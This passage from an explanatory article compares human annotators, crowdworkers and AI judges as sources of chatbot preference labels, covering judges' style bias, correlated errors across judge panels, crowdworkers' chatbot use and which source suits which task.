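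Across the chatbots, the style scores had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall scores. The correlation was 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness. Four different judges gave similar results. The near-perfect correlation doesn't prove that style determined the verdict, because a judge's overall preference for a response might have raised its style score. Similarly, the crowdworkers who found extra factual errors in irrelevant responses seem to have let their overall opinion of a response affect how they rated its accuracy.

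A second experiment avoids this problem by altering the responses. The researchers took those of one chatbot, changed them in a single respect and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again:

| Change to every response | Fall in the chatbot's score |
|---|---|
| **Repetitive, bland wording** | 8% |
| **One important fact made wrong** | 13% |
| **As short as possible** | 63% |
| **Obnoxious, sarcastic tone** | 96% |

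Most users would probably rather have a rude correct answer than a polite wrong one, at least on questions that matter to them. But the judge may have missed the wrong fact rather than treated it as unimportant. Sarcasm is obvious from the first line, whereas a judge must detect a false claim before it can penalise it, and GPT-4o missed most of the errors planted in the answers about Korean culture. The changes also differed in size, since the sarcasm ran through the whole response and the error affected one fact.

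The penalty for brevity is more troubling for anyone who wants a quick answer. GPT-4o-mini was told to keep every factual claim when it shortened the responses, so in principle readers lost little information. But extreme compression can make text hard to read, and a lighter edit might have drawn a much smaller penalty.

Feuer and colleagues also compared rankings of eight leading chatbots. Rankings from human votes on Chatbot Arena correlated at 0.65 and 0.68 with two collections of tests that have known answers, while the AI judge's rankings correlated at only 0.51 and 0.40. With eight chatbots, the difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that the voters were no more distracted from substance than the judge was.

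### What only the prompt's writer knows

A prompt is usually a short summary of what someone wants. Someone who asks for a toast to a colleague knows whether the colleague enjoys being teased, and someone who asks how to fix a laptop knows what they have already tried and whether they need it working by tonight. If the prompt leaves these details out, AI judges and hired annotators both have to guess what a typical user would want.

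This puts a limit on how accurate they can be. Suppose that 60% of prompts are clear, and that the other 40% could mean two things, which call for different responses. On each unclear prompt, 70% of users mean the more common thing. The best a judge can do is to choose the response that suits the more common meaning every time. Its highest possible accuracy is then:

60% + 0.7 × 40% = 88%

Neither a more capable model nor a careful annotator can exceed this limit without more information. If both always choose the more common meaning, they will agree on every pair and be wrong on 12% of them. An expert checking their labels would probably guess the same way and approve the errors.

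The writer can therefore be right and all three of them wrong. Arena's voters also know what they meant, so in this example a voter careless enough to be right only 90% of the time would still be slightly more accurate than the best possible judge. But knowing what you meant doesn't help you spot a false claim, as the voter with the cake pans showed.

Judges can learn some of what the writer knows if they see the earlier conversation, or if the user explains why they are asking. If this context settled half of the unclear prompts, only 20% of all prompts would still be unclear, and the limit would rise from 88% to 94%.

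## What do these errors mean for the quality of each label source?

Two label sources with the same error rate can produce data of very different quality, because different errors need different fixes. Collecting more labels for each comparison corrects for annotators' misclicks, but not for a judge's bias towards polished answers. Extra context helps a judge infer what a user meant, but it doesn't prevent either of those errors.

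### Errors that cancel out

If annotators are each right on 70% of pairs and err independently, a majority vote of three is right 78.4% of the time and a majority vote of five 83.7%. With enough such annotators, the majority would almost never be wrong. But if the annotators are all wrong on the same 30% of pairs, the majority is right 70% of the time, however many of them vote.

Real crowds fall somewhere in between. Suppose a fifth of the pairs contain a trap, such as a confident false claim, and each annotator is right on only 20% of those but on 82.5% of the rest. The average is still 70%:

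| Number of votes | Independent errors | Traps in a fifth of pairs | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| **3** | 78.4% | 75.6% | 70% |
| **5** | 83.7% | 77.9% | 70% |
| **Very many** | 100% | 80% | 70% |

With traps, extra votes correct only the slips on ordinary pairs, so accuracy levels off at about 80%.

The direction of a labeller's errors also matters, especially when the labels rank chatbots, because a more accurate labeller can produce a worse ranking if its errors favour one chatbot. Suppose chatbots A and B each give the better response in half of all pairs, but B writes more. An AI judge is right on 90% of pairs, and all its errors favour B. A person is right on only 80%, but their errors favour A and B equally often. The judge's labels show A winning 40% of the time, while the person's labels show A winning 50%, which is correct.

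*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) quotes a contractor who has worked on models for several AI companies and who sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes picked the worst one on purpose. A random choice is wrong half the time and a deliberately bad one nearly always, so sabotage does about twice as much damage per label. But a team that records who gave each label has a chance of noticing both habits, because they belong to one person.

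Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, developed a training method that does this automatically. It estimates how reliable each annotator is and how likely each label is to be correct:

chance the label is correct = pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r))

Here p is the current probability, according to the model being trained, that the labelled winner is better, and r is the annotator's estimated reliability. If p is 30%, a label has a 79% chance of being correct when r is 90%, but only a 39% chance when r is 60%. When a label is probably wrong, the method trains the model towards the other response. This raised win rates by up to 7 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge picks the winners.

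This method would fail if nearly everyone made the same mistake. The model would learn the mistake from the majority, p would rise for the wrong responses, and the few annotators who were right would look unreliable.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Teams often use several AI judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far they do, using a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The models answered 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In two of the datasets, the task is to decide whether one statement follows from another. In the third, it is to choose the more plausible of two explanations. The fourth, RewardBench, consists of preference pairs.

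Kohli marked each judge right or wrong on every item and calculated the correlation between the errors of each of the 36 possible pairs of judges. A correlation of 0 would mean that their errors were unrelated, and 1 would mean that they failed on exactly the same items. On the first dataset the average was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

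effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to fewer than three.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Nine judges with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Does it follow?** (MNLI) | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
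| **Does it follow?** (SNLI) | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| **Better explanation** (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| **Preference pairs** (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On the preference pairs, the panel did worse than its best member. This comparison slightly understates the panel's value, because a team can't tell which judge is best without an answer key. On MNLI, the panel scored 4.5 points above the nine judges' average of 67.5%. Using a panel is a reasonable way to guard against choosing a bad judge, but it provides much less information than nine independent opinions would.

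Some of the errors the judges shared may not be real mistakes. In the first three datasets, the answer key was the most common answer among 100 people, so where those people were split, all nine judges could miss the key without being wrong. But even on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes.

Using judges from different developers hardly helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any two judges on MNLI, with a correlation of 0.60. When the judges reasoned step by step, their errors became more similar and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, apart from one unstable method that did better on RewardBench and worse elsewhere.

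Unanimous agreement among judges is also weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine judges gave the same answer on MNLI, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli calculates that this rate would have been about 0.02% if the judges had been independent.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, report a similarly small gain from combining AI judges. An ensemble matched 68.6% of votes from Chatbot Arena, and the best single judge matched 67.7%. Careless votes and differences in taste would lower both figures, so not all of the mismatches come from errors the judges share.

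### How independent are people?

Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the labels from the nine models. This comparison favours people because the answer key was the majority view of the same crowd. If most people misread an item, their misreading was marked as correct and never counted as a shared error.

Human raters' errors look less independent when the answer key comes from elsewhere. When people fact-checked Gemini's sentences, the majority vote of five or six raters was right 80.6% of the time, while three equally accurate raters with independent errors would have reached 84%. By this measure, the group was worth fewer than three independent raters, so it wasn't much better than Kohli's panel.

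Crowdworkers tend to make the same error when something in the task causes it, such as an assertive tone or a false date that sounds plausible. Misclicks and lapses of attention are more likely to be independent. A second crowdworker is therefore good protection against a misclick, but catching a plausible false date requires someone who will look it up.

### Combining people and models

A person and an AI judge may make different mistakes, so their labels could be more useful together than either source alone. The most detailed evidence on preference labels comes from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which used human "gold" labels to guide the models' "silver" ones. It employed fewer than 20 trained annotators, who spent 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each pair.

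After months of this work, the researchers concluded that models are more efficient and reliable than human annotators on mathematics and code, since few annotators are experts in every kind of problem. They also compared four ways of labelling pairs with the project's gold labels:

| Who labelled the pairs | Agreement on objective pairs | Agreement on subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Models alone** | 75% | 63% |
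| **People without AI tools** | 81% | 76% |
| **Models with human curation** | 87% | 77% |
| **Models with human curation and retrieved examples** | 93% | 84% |

The retrieved examples were up to eight similar pairs that people had already labelled, which the model saw before making its choice.

In the top two rows, models alone did worse than people on objective pairs, which seems to contradict the claim about mathematics and code. The result and the claim could both be true, because objective pairs also include factual questions, which often need a web search. The project didn't report agreement on mathematics and code separately, so the claim is based on the researchers' experience.

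The gold labels aren't a neutral standard either, because they came from the same project. The annotators who made them could consult AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were also used as judges. If GPT-4o misled an annotator, GPT-4o as a judge would later agree with the wrong label, while a person working without AI might choose the better response and be marked wrong. The retrieved examples also came from the gold set, so a model could learn the annotators' preferences from them as well as the right answers. This may help explain why the examples raised agreement even on subjective pairs.

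Training results avoid this problem because they don't use the gold labels as the standard. The researchers had people check labels under three conditions, trained a reward model on each resulting set of labels, and averaged each model's scores on public tests. The starting score was 71.0. It rose by 0.4 points when people saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 1.1 when they also had model-written guidance on what to look for in each pair. With the full procedure, which added search engines and AI assistants, it rose by 3.2.

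The three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them, so the 0.4-point difference may not be a real effect. The 3.2-point gain is much harder to dismiss, but the annotators got AI advice and looked things up at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

Over a longer run, models did worse without human guidance. After eight rounds of filtering, the reward model scored 74.2 when models worked alone and 79.0 when human labels guided them. The project couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models on all its data, and current judges might need less guidance.

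### Labels for pleasing users and labels for being right

Frick and colleagues tested what makes a reward model useful by training nine chatbots, each with a different reward model. Each reward model scored 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers took the highest-scoring response as the winner and another response as the loser. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each reward model's pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes comparing the nine chatbots and three unmodified models.

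The researchers had also measured how often each reward model agreed with earlier Arena votes and how often it picked the correct answer to questions with an answer key. Both measures predicted how well the resulting chatbot did with users, but agreement with votes predicted it better. The best measures reached a correlation of about 0.77. Scores on the older RewardBench were negatively correlated with success.

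Nine chatbots are too few to be sure of the order, since a measured correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true one from about 0.2 to 0.95. A wrong order would also make only a modest difference, because the best of the nine would beat the worst in about 56% of votes.

Human votes also had a built-in advantage, because the earlier votes and the final ones came from the same website. If Arena's visitors like bulleted lists, a reward model that gives them higher scores will match the old votes well and produce a chatbot that wins new ones. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final results for style, the link with human preferences weakened slightly and the link with correctness didn't change.

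The experiment measured success in votes, so a chatbot that persuaded people with a wrong answer counted as a success. If the researchers had instead measured how many problems the chatbots solved, accuracy on questions with known answers might well have been the better predictor.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* compares the effects of different labels more directly, by training a reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. The model trained on 100,000 Arena votes was the best at predicting other Arena votes, at 69.4%, but picked the correct answer only 60.3% of the time. The model that picked correct answers most often, 64.4% of the time, was trained on a collection of reasoning problems called UltraInteract, and it predicted only 60.0% of the votes. The trade-off isn't strict, because a model trained on a smaller set of Arena votes scored 67.1% on votes and 64.0% on correct answers.

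As a group, the project's AI judges also picked the correct answer on JudgeBench more often than its best reward model did (87.8% versus 83.4%), but they predicted Arena votes less accurately (75.7% versus 79.8%).

A developer has to decide what the labels are for. A company that wants people to enjoy its chatbot needs labels that reflect its users' tastes, including a liking for bulleted lists, and so needs them from people like those users. Those labels could harm a mathematics tutor, because a student who can't spot the false step in a proof may prefer the response that contains it. Most chatbots have to do both jobs, so developers can use an answer key for the proofs and people's preferences for the conversation.

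### When the human label comes from a chatbot

Some human labels may come from AI, because crowdworkers can paste a task into a chatbot and submit its answer. Estimates of how many do so vary widely. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used a language model for a summarising task. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy in 2025, with about 50 people in each group. They suspected AI use by over 80% of people on Mechanical Turk but under 10% on Prolific. They relied on signs such as pasted text, so they couldn't confirm individual cases.

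In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) observed AI use directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, with the workers' records of 712,930 completed tasks. ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of the tasks. Although 68% of the workers had used it at least once, 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted tasks.

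The true figure could be higher, because most of these workers also used other chatbots. It could also be lower for Prolific as a whole, since the study left out people who rarely use ChatGPT. Either way, AI use probably explains little of the human error in the studies that recruited through Prolific.

Preference labelling may be no safer from chatbot use than writing, even though it can take only a click. About half of the assisted tasks involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Assistance was also more common on longer and better-paid tasks, and researchers approved payment for 99.6% of assisted work. Assistance was concentrated among a few workers, which matters for small labelling teams. If 2 people in a team of 40 copy every answer from a chatbot and everyone does the same amount of work, 5% of the labels are the chatbot's.

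Some professional contractors also use AI to do their work. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes contractors who read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several responses. Contractors on OpenAI projects told Cox that people had lost their jobs for using AI, which the rules forbid, but nobody gave a rate of AI use. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, suspicious punctuation and very fast work. These checks may expose a pasted critique but would rarely reveal that a contractor had copied an AI's choice between two responses.

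Copying makes the two sources less independent. Suppose a person and an AI judge are each right on 75% of pairs, with independent errors, and a team trusts the labels on which they agree. Now suppose some of the human labels are copies of the judge's answers, or of answers from a model with the same errors:

| Share of human labels copied | How often the two sources agree | How often they are right when they agree |
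|---|---|---|
| **None** | 62.5% | 90% |
| **1%** | 62.9% | 90% |
| **40%** | 77.5% | 82% |
| **80%** | 92.5% | 77% |

The effect is negligible at the rate seen on Prolific, but at the rates suspected on Mechanical Turk, agreement looks far better while the labels that pass the check get worse. The team would also find fewer disputed pairs, and might conclude that its judge was nearly as good as a person even though it had mostly compared the judge with itself.

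AI help doesn't necessarily make a label less accurate. The annotators whose work most improved Skywork's reward model had AI assistants and instructions not to rely on them completely. But a team that wants to evaluate its AI judge still needs some labels from people who worked without AI.

### Which source to use for which task

For each kind of task, the table lists the label source with better evidence behind it. Some rows are based on older models or on people who worked under poor conditions, so newer judges or better annotators could change them.

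| Task | Better-supported source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics, logic and exam questions** | An answer key, or a strong reasoning model if there is none | Li and colleagues: GPT-6 matched 93% of JudgeBench's key |
| **Finding bugs in short programs** | An AI judge, with a person to remove false alarms | McAleese and colleagues: models caught more planted bugs than contractors |
| **Judging web pages and games** | People who run the program | Zhuo and colleagues: experts matched voters far more often than AI judges did |
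| **Checking a text against a supplied source** | An AI judge when it is confident, otherwise careful annotators | Nahum and colleagues: models won over two thirds of high-confidence disputes |
| **Checking facts with no source supplied** | People with a search engine and enough time | Jain and colleagues: raters 75% to 83% accurate; Li and colleagues: GPT-5.4 near chance on other items |
| **Applying a written definition** | An AI judge rather than ordinary crowdworkers | Hartmann: best model 94.5%, crowdworkers 69% |
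| **Checking several demands in one prompt** | Careful people | *IF-RewardBench*: people ranked responses better than Gemini 3 Pro |
| **Health advice** | Several specialists | Szymanski and colleagues: specialists matched each other more often than GPT-4 |
| **Answers to a researcher's own question** | The researcher who asked | *SciArena*: a colleague matched 82% of votes, o3 65% |
| **Predicting which chatbot users will like** | Votes from similar users | Frick and colleagues: human votes predicted success better than correctness |
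| **Labelling millions of training pairs** | Models guided by human labels | *Skywork-Reward-V2*: better reward models than with AI filtering alone |
| **Matters of taste** | No single label; record how people split | Zhang and colleagues: style lay behind many disagreements |
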